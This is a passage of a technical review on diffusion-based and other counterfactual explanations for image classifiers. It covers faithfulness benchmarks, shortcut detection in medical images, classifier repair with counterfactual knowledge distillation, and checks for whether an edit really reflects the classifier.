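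Three of their scores relate to faithfulness. The non-adversarial rate is the share of flips that also occur with a newly trained copy of the classifier, as in the ablation of SCE.

The dominant-feature rate concerns two competing features, such as the brightness of the background and that of the square. It is how often the dominant feature changes in the counterfactuals, divided by how often that feature really dominates. If the background dominates in 90 of 100 cases but changes in only 45 counterfactuals, the rate is 50 per cent.

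The third score, the gain, measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (error rate before)

Accuracy here means accuracy on test images without the planted correlation. If repair raises it from 60 to 80 per cent, it removes half of the errors, so the gain is 50 per cent.

| Data | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant-feature rate | Gain |
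|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag | DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
| Copyright tag | FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% | 8.3% |
| Copyright tag | ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Copyright tag | SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Squares | DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Squares | FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| Squares | ACE | 3.4% | 100.0% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
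| Squares | SCE | 100.0% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Camelyon17 | DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| Camelyon17 | FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Camelyon17 | SCE | 53.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% | 22.0% |

On the copyright-tag data, DiME flips far more answers than ACE, but only about one in eight of its flips also occurs in the copy. Multiplying the flip rate by the share of flips that also occur in the copy gives the share of all attempts that end in a confirmed flip: 11 per cent for DiME, 9 for FastDiME, 19 for ACE and 94 for SCE. On the squares data, ACE has a perfect non-adversarial rate, but only 3.4 per cent of its attempts flipped the answer, so its share of confirmed flips is also 3.4 per cent.

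The squares also show that a confirmed flip does not prove an explanation has found the feature the classifier mainly relies on. Here that feature is the background, which DiME hardly ever changed, so a user looking at its pictures would have missed the shortcut. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures to a bias towards features that cover few pixels.

SCE loses its lead on the ordinary "smile" task without a tag. ACE flipped 99.0 per cent of the answers with a non-adversarial rate of 98.0 per cent, compared with 81.0 and 92.6 per cent for SCE. That makes about 97 per cent confirmed flips for ACE and 75 per cent for SCE, the lowest of the four methods. The older methods evidently find the feature a classifier relies on when it is as small and localised as a mouth, but they have trouble when it covers much of the image or when a second feature competes with it.

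Bender and his co-authors designed both SCE and these tests, which favour what SCE was built to do, such as finding edits that also work on a copy of the classifier. The dominant-feature rate favours methods that make large changes, and a value above 100 per cent, such as SCE's on the squares, means that the feature changed more often than it should have. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, calls such scores "necessary but not sufficient", because a meaningless edit can score well if it happens to work on both networks. The paper gives the gain the most weight, since it comes from real test images.

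The non-adversarial rate could also err in the other direction. A copy only approximates the original, so if it misses a feature that the original uses, the test counts a faithful edit of that feature as adversarial.

### Editing the shortcut instead of the answer

Weng and colleagues developed FastDiME mainly for a different test, in which they add or remove a suspected shortcut in an image and check whether the classifier under study changes its prediction. A second classifier, trained to detect the shortcut, guides the edit. The classifier under study plays no part in the edit, so the search cannot exploit quirks in its weights, as an ordinary counterfactual search can.

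In one experiment, the task was to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, and the suspected shortcut was a pacemaker. Patients with heart disease often have one, so a classifier can learn to look for the device instead of the disease. Weng and colleagues put together training sets in which 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the patients with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker, and trained a classifier on each. They then used FastDiME to switch the pacemaker on or off in a balanced set of test images, and measured how far the predicted probability moved. They repeated the experiment with three other shortcuts:

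| Task | Shortcut | Average change, 100% set | Average change, 75% set | Average change, 50% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler marks | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In all four tasks, the predictions moved furthest for the classifiers trained on the most biased data. This is good evidence that the edits reveal the shortcut, since the training sets were meant to differ only in the strength of the planted correlation.

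Some of the measured effect may have nothing to do with the shortcut. Even the classifier from the balanced 50 per cent set changed its predictions by 0.12 on average when a pacemaker was added or removed. But these changes had no consistent direction and nearly cancelled out, leaving a net change of only 0.01 to 0.02. For the classifier from the fully biased set, the predicted probability of an enlarged heart differed by 0.40 on average, in a consistent direction, for patients who really had a pacemaker, and by 0.26 in the opposite direction for those who didn't. The net change is therefore the better measure, because the effects of the generator's incidental changes to the image mostly cancel out.

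One could also look for shortcuts without a generator, by comparing a classifier's accuracy on biased and balanced test images. In the fully biased case, the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) fell from 0.98 to 0.58. But Weng and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot identify the cause. If X-rays with pacemakers usually also have text markers, accuracy would fall whichever of the two the classifier had learned to use. An edit that removes only the pacemaker tests whether the classifier uses it, and requires no diagnosis for the test images.

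The conclusion depends on the edit removing only the pacemaker, but a generator trained on the same X-rays may have learned to associate pacemakers with enlarged hearts. If it shrinks the heart while removing the device, even a sound classifier will change its prediction. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the pacemaker detector only on images of diseased patients and used FastDiME's mask to keep the edit local. They concede that the edits sometimes change more than they should. The test also works only for a shortcut that someone already suspects and has labelled. Finding an unexpected one, such as a hospital tag, still requires counterfactuals guided by the classifier under study.

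### Repairing the classifier

Weng and colleagues suggest that their edited images could also serve as training data to remove a shortcut, but they did not try it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), the method behind the gain score, does this with ordinary counterfactuals. A teacher compares each training image with its counterfactual and picks out the counterfactuals in which only something irrelevant has changed. The classifier then trains on these as well, with the original images' labels. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the method. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from people around it.) Bender and Morik used CFKD with DiDAE to repair classifiers.

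Suppose adding a tag to a photo of an unsmiling man makes the classifier label it "smiling". The man still isn't smiling, so the teacher labels the picture "not smiling", and it is added to the training data with that label. Such pictures were rare in the original data, and with enough of them the tag no longer predicts the label. The 2023 version also kept counterfactuals in which the right feature had changed, and gave them the new label. Later versions discard these because they mostly add to groups that are already large.

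*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) tested CFKD with SCE as the explainer. The accuracies below are averages over the four combinations of class and shortcut, so that rare combinations count as much as common ones. In the last task, the classifier must tell whether a rat's ovarian follicle is growing. Growing follicles have extra layers of cells, but they are also usually larger, a correlation that occurs naturally and did not have to be planted.

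| Task | Shortcut | Before | Unguided diffusion edits | Best other repair method | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Background | 51.1% | 54.9% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 63.1% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 55.3% | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | Size | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

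The other repair methods had an advantage because they received correct labels for the shortcut and CFKD did not. The column for unguided edits is the most useful control for working out what caused CFKD's improvement. The same diffusion model produced these images without guidance from the classifier, and they helped little or not at all, so the improvement can't come just from showing the classifier more generated images.

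The improvement from counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) can, however, come from the teacher. In most of these experiments, the teacher was an oracle network trained on data without the planted correlation, so it had already learned what the classifier was supposed to learn. In a separate test on the squares, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher who accepted and rejected pictures at random reduced its accuracy to chance. Bender and colleagues take this as proof that the improvement depends on the teacher's knowledge. CFKD even helped when the training data contained no planted correlation. They attribute this to other, unknown shortcuts, but the oracle had also learned from a larger dataset, and some of what it learned may have reached the classifier through the oracle's labels.

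When they replaced SCE with other explainers, ACE raised the accuracy for the copyright tag to 79.4 per cent, almost the same as SCE's 79.6, even though nearly half of ACE's flips in the earlier benchmark had failed to carry over to a copy of the classifier. DiME reached 62.1 per cent and FastDiME 60.6, slightly less than the unguided edits. Their guidance therefore added nothing measurable on this task to what the generator and its random noise achieved.

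The gain is also less stable than its place in these comparisons would suggest. Four papers from the same group report repair of a classifier on the squares. The column for the CFKD paper converts its accuracies into gains:

| Explainer | SCE paper, 2025 | CFKD paper, 2025 | Bender and Morik, 2026 | Follow-up, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 9.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% |
| ACE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
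| FastDiME | −3.3% | 75.7% | 8.8% | 66.3% |

SCE's gain was around 90 per cent in the first three papers. The figures for the older methods vary so much that a single experiment is weak evidence about them. Only the October figures are averages, taken over four random seeds. ACE's standard deviation in them was as large as its mean, so it probably repaired the classifier with some seeds and not with others.

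Repair is also only loosely related to the fidelity scores. In October, only 8.0 per cent of DiME's attempts on the squares ended in a flip that a copy of the classifier repeated, but the gain was still 69.1 per cent. On the blond-hair task in Bender and Morik's comparison, SCE had more than three times as many confirmed flips as ACE, but its gain was 23.4 per cent against ACE's 19.9. This may be because a picture can be a useful training example without being a good explanation. Training on an edit that brightens the background just enough to flip one network, but not its copy, can still teach that network to ignore the background. Even an adversarial example with its original label is useful training data, since robust training uses such examples.

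A successful repair therefore shows that the counterfactuals, taken together, contained information about the classifier's errors that a teacher could use, but not that any particular picture identified the reason for a decision. A repair can also fail even when the pictures are faithful. If a classifier relies on the right feature, faithful counterfactuals will change that feature, and CFKD discards them all.

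Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared CFKD with four other repair methods under harder conditions. In most datasets, each rare combination of class and shortcut had just eight training images. CFKD achieved the best average accuracy in six of nine cases. It failed on a version of Camelyon17 in which only one combination was rare. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4 per cent and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent, while three of the other methods raised the average to at least 81 per cent. Bender helped to develop CFKD, so the study is not independent. Five of its nine CFKD results are identical to those in the 2025 paper and presumably come from the same runs.

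The October 2026 follow-up extends DiDAE, which edits the codes of a large pretrained network one direction at a time. Each edit now stops at the limit of the values found in real images, so weak directions no longer lead to extreme codes. Bender and colleagues use the extended method to search thousands of directions for ones a classifier relies on. A direction scores a point, called a verified flip, only if the edited picture changes the real classifier's answer and the intended feature has moved, according to the pretrained network. The teacher then judges each direction once, from a collage of examples, instead of every picture.

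They tried this on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ordinary ImageNet photographs, without a planted shortcut. The directions with the most verified flips included railway tracks, with 40, and graffiti. The pictures showed that the tracks direction stood for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general. Earlier research had already identified graffiti as a spurious feature of freight cars, and the method found it although nobody had specified it in advance. One round of repair for the tracks raised the average accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent. That is a small improvement on a classifier that was already accurate, and the teacher was the paper's first author.

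Comparing counterfactuals from before and after a repair gives more direct evidence of faithfulness than the improvement in accuracy does. Bender and colleagues show such pairs for the same photographs. Before the repair, SCE changed the background of the squares, the copyright tag, the make-up of people whose hair colour was being classified, and the size of the follicles. Afterwards, it changed the square itself, the facial expression, the hair colour and the cells inside the follicle. Only the classifier had changed, so the difference between the two edits must largely come from it. These are selected examples, but the CFKD paper also defines a score that could extend the comparison to a whole dataset. The score is the share of counterfactuals in which the teacher agrees that the right feature has changed, and the paper uses it mainly to decide when to stop retraining.

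## What a realistic counterfactual guarantees and what it does not

Most users have one classifier and one edited picture, so they cannot compare edits from before and after a repair. Take the smiling woman again. In the edited photograph, her lips are closed, her cheeks are flatter and her earrings are gone, and the classifier now answers "not smiling". Someone looking at the two pictures might draw any of these conclusions:

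| Claim | Does the new answer establish it? |
|---|---|
| This whole change flips this classifier | Yes |
| Every part of the change was needed | No |
| No smaller change would have been enough | No |
| The picture is probable among real photographs | No |
| She would look like this if she had not smiled | No |

The first claim is certain, provided one runs the classifier on the picture people will see. Saving an image usually rounds its colour values to 256 levels, which can erase a faint pattern that the flip depended on. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues note in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that every valid counterfactual matches the model's prediction by construction, so the match cannot show which of several valid pictures is the most faithful.

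### Which parts were needed

To find out whether removing the earrings mattered, one can paste them back into the edited photograph and run the classifier again. If it still predicts "not smiling", removing them was not necessary to change the prediction. One can then do the same with the lips and the cheeks.

However, restoring one part at a time can mislead. Suppose the original photograph has a score of 1, where a positive score means "smiling". Closing the lips lowers the score by 1.2 and flattening the cheeks lowers it by 1.1, so the edited picture scores −1.3. Restoring only the lips raises the score to −0.1, and restoring only the cheeks raises it to −0.2. Neither change looks necessary, because the score stays negative each time, but restoring both parts brings it back to 1.

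Testing combinations is therefore safer, but ten parts already have 1,024 of them. A quicker way is to restore the parts one at a time and undo any restoration that brings back the old answer. In the example, restoring the lips first leaves only the cheeks changed, and vice versa. Both results are correct, since either change alone is enough to change the answer.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, use two related conditions to explain the classification of an unedited image. A set of pixels is a "sufficient explanation" if the classification stays the same when all other pixels are blanked, and no smaller part of the set is enough to preserve it. For a "complete explanation", blanking only the pixels in the set must also change the classification. When testing part of an edit, it is better to fill the remaining pixels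 from the original photograph than to blank them, because the result looks more like a real picture. But a broad smile between flat cheeks still looks odd, and the classifier may respond to that oddness.

Alipour and colleagues ask the same questions about a whole population. Their necessity score estimates how often images that have an attribute and get the favourable answer would lose that answer without the attribute. Their sufficiency score estimates how often images that lack the attribute and get the unfavourable answer would get the favourable one if the attribute were added. But their generator changes other attributes along with the intended one, which they count as realistic because attributes influence one another. A score for baldness therefore includes the effect of everything else that changed with it.

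### Why a search cannot rule out a closer counterfactual

The distance from an input to a valid counterfactual is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest one. A closer one may exist, because a gradient-based search can stop at a local minimum.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, show how a dishonest lender could exploit this. An auditor compares how much rejected men and rejected women would have to change to get a loan, and accepts the model if the average distances are similar. The lender trains the model together with a small perturbation δ, in two stages:

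1. Find a δ and a model such that the model is accurate and tends to accept rejected men once δ is added to their records.
2. Keep δ fixed and continue training, so that the auditor's search finds equally distant counterfactuals for both groups but much closer ones for men's records with δ added.

In one example, the perturbation δ changes a man's age by half a year. On data about loans and violent crime, the perturbation made the required change 2 to 20 times smaller for the favoured group, with no loss of accuracy. The auditor mistakenly treats the distance the search found as the shortest one.

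Slack and colleagues found that counterfactual searches were more robust when they started from a randomly perturbed input, used fewer features or explained a simpler model. They tested four search methods on tabular data, none of them based on diffusion. Diffusion methods start from noise, which is similar to perturbing the input, but most of them also follow a gradient, so an auditor has no more reason to assume that their counterfactuals are the closest possible.

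### Probable pictures and causal claims

A picture that looks real need not be probable. The generator may draw earrings on too many faces or too few, and nobody could tell from one face. Testing the generator separately from the explanations can reveal such errors. *GRAIL* (2026), a paper on explaining time-series models, does this with real observations that the generator has not seen. If the generator's uncertainty is accurate, a tenth of these observations should fall into each tenth of its predicted distribution. The largest gap between the actual and ideal cumulative shares ranged from 0.23 to 0.40, where 0 is perfect. The gap was largest for the kinds of data on which the explanations scored as most faithful.

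*GRAIL* also warns that a more powerful generator can raise the measured faithfulness, so a good score is weak evidence of a good generator. One could test a face generator by covering the ears in real photographs, having it fill them in many times, and comparing how often it draws earrings with how often the people wore them.

The last claim in the table is about causes. To say how the woman would have looked if she had not smiled, one needs to know what a smile affects. A structural causal model represents this by writing each variable as a function of its direct causes and some independent noise:

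x_k := f_k(causes of x_k, u_k)

Sanchez and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation*, build such a model, Diff-SCM, from a diffusion model. It answers a causal question in three steps:

1. Abduction: run the diffusion process forwards without randomness to recover the noise u that belongs to this image.
2. Action: set the cause to its new value and remove the influence of its own causes.
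3. Prediction: denoise from u, guided by a classifier that predicts the cause from the image.

Sanchez and Tsaftaris tested only two variables, a class and an image that the class is assumed to cause, so the second step had nothing to remove. The third step then uses the same kind of guidance as the explanation methods. The result is causal because of the assumed graph, which the images cannot confirm. They also train their own classifier, on noisy images, to represent the relation between class and image, rather than explaining the decisions of an existing classifier.

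They acknowledge that a third variable influencing both class and image would be a problem. An ordinarily trained classifier would learn to use that variable, and its gradient would then change it too. They also note that the true counterfactual image is never available for comparison. Slack and colleagues state that "counterfactual" in "counterfactual explanation" does not have its causal meaning.

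### A feature that the classifier ignores

One more feature in the example with mouth shape x₁ and faint texture x₂ shows how a generator's knowledge gets into an edit. Let x₃ be a visible feature with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. It could be the height of the cheeks or the size of the earrings. The score is still

s = x₁ + 10 · x₂

so x₃ has no influence on it. As before, the input has a score of 1, and the most plausible flip is the smallest change in units of the data's spread. With w = (1, 10, 0), it is

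δ = −Σw / (w·Σw) = −(1, 0.001, 0.8)/1.01

or about (−0.99, −0.001, −0.79). The feature that the classifier ignores changes almost as much as the mouth.

The size of that change comes from the data. For a correlation of ρ, the change is −ρ/1.01, so a generator trained on photographs with a correlation of 0.2 would change x₃ by only −0.20 for the same classifier. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) raises a similar concern that the external encoder in Khorram and Li's method may introduce a bias that does not match the classifier.

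Different classifiers can also get nearly the same edit. Suppose a second classifier has the score s = x₃, which is again 1 for the input. Its most plausible flip is (−0.8, 0, −1). The gradients of the two classifiers are at right angles, but the edits are only 13° apart. Both edits change the mouth and the earrings together, so a viewer could hardly tell which classifier uses which feature.

One might hope that a penalty on the size of the edit would remove the unnecessary change. Adding c · ‖δ‖² to the squared distance in units of spread makes the solution proportional to (Σ⁻¹ + cI)⁻¹w, which gives:

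| Weight c of the penalty | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | x₂ in standard deviations | Change in x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.99 | −0.001 | 0.1 | −0.79 |
| 1 | −0.98 | −0.002 | 0.2 | −0.57 |
| 10 | −0.89 | −0.011 | 1.1 | −0.15 |
| 100 | −0.50 | −0.050 | 5.0 | −0.01 |

With equal weight on closeness and plausibility, x₃ still changes by −0.57. A penalty strong enough to keep x₃ almost unchanged pushes x₂ far outside its normal range, and the edit becomes adversarial again. Restoring x₃ after the search works better, since the score does not change. The restored edit is somewhat less realistic, at 1.65 units of spread from the original instead of 1.0, because faces with this combination of features are less common.

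The example also shows that whether x₁ causes x₃ is a separate question from whether the classifier uses x₃. If smiling lifts the cheeks, so that x₃ = 0.8 · x₁ + noise, then lowering x₁ by 0.99 would lower x₃ by 0.79. If people smile more and wear larger earrings because they are at a party, closing the mouth would not change the earrings. The correlation is 0.8 in both cases, so a generator trained only on photographs makes the same edit. The classifier does not use x₃ in either case.

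Such changes come from correlations and also from the generator redrawing details at random. In DiME, this redrawing flipped 8.6 per cent of the classifier's predictions without any guidance.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) deliberately leaves out the classifier. It takes two sets of medical images, such as images of healthy people and of patients, separates what the sets share from what is specific to each, and swaps only the specific parts. The paper presents independence from a classifier's biases, including its shortcuts, as an advantage. That makes sense for studying a disease, but someone checking whether a classifier relies on a hospital tag needs a counterfactual that shows those biases.

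### What the realistic edit leaves out

The score is ten times as sensitive to a unit of x₂ as to a unit of x₁, but the most plausible flip changes x₂ by only a thousandth, which makes it look as if the classifier ignores the texture. If a new camera added 0.1 to x₂ in every photograph, all the scores would rise by 1, and a serious face with a score of −0.5 would count as smiling, which nobody could have predicted from the realistic edit.

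Ilyas and colleagues consider hiding such features a serious fault. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor a tail or ears over an equally predictive pattern that people cannot see. Methods that force an explanation to look sensible therefore hide part of what the model uses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on such patterns, an explanation cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They propose changing how the models are trained. Their argument applies directly to diffusion models, which are particularly effective at making explanations look sensible.

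A second version of their experiment with relabelled images supports the premise. This time they replaced each class with a fixed other class instead of choosing the new labels at random. The visible content of the training images then consistently matched the wrong label, so a network could learn the right answer only from the invisible patterns. A network trained on these images still classified 43.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, and 64.4 per cent on a restricted version of ImageNet, so the invisible patterns must have outweighed the visible content in many cases.

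Most users want to know why the classifier treats one photograph differently from another, not how it would react to a texture that no camera produces. In the example, the variance of the score across real photographs is 1 + 100 · 0.0001, or 1.01. The mouth contributes 1 of this, or 99 per cent. An edit that changes only the mouth therefore explains nearly all of the differences in score that a user will see.

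But the 99 per cent is specific to the example, and the share may be much lower for a real classifier. In the first version of the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, invisible patterns were enough for a network to classify most ordinary photographs correctly, even at the patterns' natural strength. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) highlights another of their findings, that networks became less accurate on natural images when the training images lacked these patterns. It also raises the question of whether people would use the patterns too if they could see them.

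The two sides may be closer for some features than for others. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that look meaningless on their own but are tied to visible features from patterns that are only artefacts of the dataset. If a pattern is tied to the mouth, a realistic edit of the mouth should change it too, and the explanation loses little. An independent artefact is more of a problem, because a realistic edit may hardly change it, as with x₂.

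The reply is convincing for a classifier that will keep seeing the same kind of photographs, but only after someone has measured how much the invisible features contribute. A realistic edit alone is not enough if the classifier will face new cameras or deliberate attacks.

### Two definitions of faithfulness

Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish plausible counterfactuals from faithful ones. A counterfactual x′ is plausible if it could have come from the real distribution of the target class, p(x | y′), and faithful if it could have come from p_θ(x | y′), the distribution that the classifier has learned for that class. To sample from the learned distribution, they treat the classifier's raw score for the class as a log-probability, start from a random input, and repeatedly adjust it to raise the score while adding noise. They measure unfaithfulness as the average distance from the counterfactual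 to these samples, and implausibility as the average distance from the counterfactual to real examples of the class.

Their own method, ECCCo, has no generator. It searches for an input that the classifier assigns to the target class with a high raw score and little uncertainty. The comparison below uses a table of Californian housing data. REVISE searches the codes of an autoencoder, and lower values are better:

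| Classifier | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | Wachter and colleagues' search | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Networks also trained to generate data | Wachter and colleagues' search | 1.71 | 0.99 |

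For the ordinary networks, REVISE's generator makes the counterfactuals much more plausible but less faithful than ECCCo's. For networks that have learned to generate realistic records, REVISE does about as well as ECCCo on both measures. Realism and faithfulness therefore need not conflict if the classifier has learned what the data look like. On handwritten digits, the differences in unfaithfulness were tiny. With a simple network, ECCCo scored 0.243 and REVISE 0.248.

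The definition has a weakness for ordinary classifiers. Adding the same amount to every class's raw score leaves the classifier's predictions unchanged, but it changes p_θ if the amount varies between inputs. The measure can therefore depend on something that has no effect on the classifier's decisions. It also favours ECCCo, which optimises the same raw score used to generate the samples.

In the October 2026 follow-up on DiDAE, Bender and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful counterfactual. It must lie on the data manifold, the classifier must also assign the target class to its realistic neighbours, and the change must point along the normal of the decision boundary, the direction in which the classifier responds most strongly. They say that nobody can check these conditions directly in high dimensions, so they use scores such as agreement with a retrained copy.

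In the three-feature example, the first and third conditions are incompatible if one measures angles between the raw features. The cosine between the most plausible flip and the boundary's normal is only 0.08. A change along the normal would have a cosine of 1, but it is the adversarial change from the two-feature example, which leads far off the manifold. One has to decide which distance matters before asking whether an edit is faithful. In their earlier paper on SCE, Bender and colleagues consider a poor-quality picture that correctly shows the features more valuable than a beautiful one that does not.

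### Counterfactuals without a generator

Kelly and colleagues object that diffusion methods explain one black box with another. Their alternative for medical images, published in September 2026, takes the new pixel values from real scans. To turn a scan that the classifier calls healthy into one that it calls diseased, the method works as follows:

1. In advance, find an explanation for each training scan that the classifier calls diseased, in the form of a minimal set of pixels as described above.
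2. Find the diseased scan closest to the healthy one.
3. List the different pixel values in its explanation.
4. Place a small rectangle on the healthy scan, at the centre of that explanation or where a clinician chooses.
5. Move the pixels in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest values on the list, and run the classifier after each step.
6. If the answer does not change, try a larger rectangle. If it does, smooth the edges.

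The procedure uses no randomness or extra training, and every new value is traceable to a particular scan. On 560 brain scans, the version with complete explanations changed the classifier's answer in 85 per cent of cases within an LPIPS distance of 0.25. On 277 photographs of skin lesions, it succeeded in 67 per cent of cases within 0.48. A diffusion method and a GAN did worse at small distances. On the skin images, they succeeded more often when larger changes were allowed, but some of the diffusion method's pictures looked like a completely different sample.

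Removing the generator also removes the protection against adversarial examples. Kelly and colleagues set clinical realism aside because they want to expose a classifier that reacts to a harmless alteration. But any image close to the original passes their test if it changes the classifier's answer, so images from Wachter and colleagues' gradient search could also pass. Kelly and colleagues do not report whether the same images also change the answer of a retrained copy of the classifier.

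The edit now depends on other choices instead of the generator. The method needs a varied set of diseased scans, and returns nothing if no rectangle works. Step 3 keeps the brightness values from the diseased scan but discards their arrangement, so the method may fail for a classifier that responds to the shape or texture of a tumour. Kelly and colleagues leave the question of whether clinicians find the pictures useful to later work.

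### Controls that a user can run

Several checks are possible with any of these methods, and each catches a different error:

- Choose the photographs and settings in advance, and show the failures. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* recommends this because selected examples can make any method look good.
- Repeat the edit with the same random noise but no guidance, to see the generator's own redrawing. This does not catch x₃, which changes only when the mouth does.
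- Restore the parts of the edit, singly and in combination. This does catch x₃.
- Use a second generator trained on different photographs. If the earrings disappear with one generator and stay with the other, the classifier is unlikely to be the reason.
- Replace the classifier with a network with random weights, the test that exposed the influence of DVCE's robust helper.
- Run retrained copies of the classifier on both pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* uses four copies and compares the change in their average output with the usual difference between real images of the two classes. A ratio near 0 points to a quirk of one network, and a ratio near 1 to a real feature of the data, though possibly an invisible one.
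- Crop or rotate the edited picture slightly. In the same paper, 86 per cent of the adversarial examples designed not to work on other networks went back to their original label after such changes. But 95 per cent of ordinary adversarial examples kept their new label, so passing this test proves little.
- Run a plain gradient attack as well, and report how small a change is enough. This reveals a sensitivity to features like x₂, which the realistic edit conceals.
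- Test the suspected feature without the generator, by photographing the same people with and without earrings, much as Jeanneret and colleagues did with frowns.
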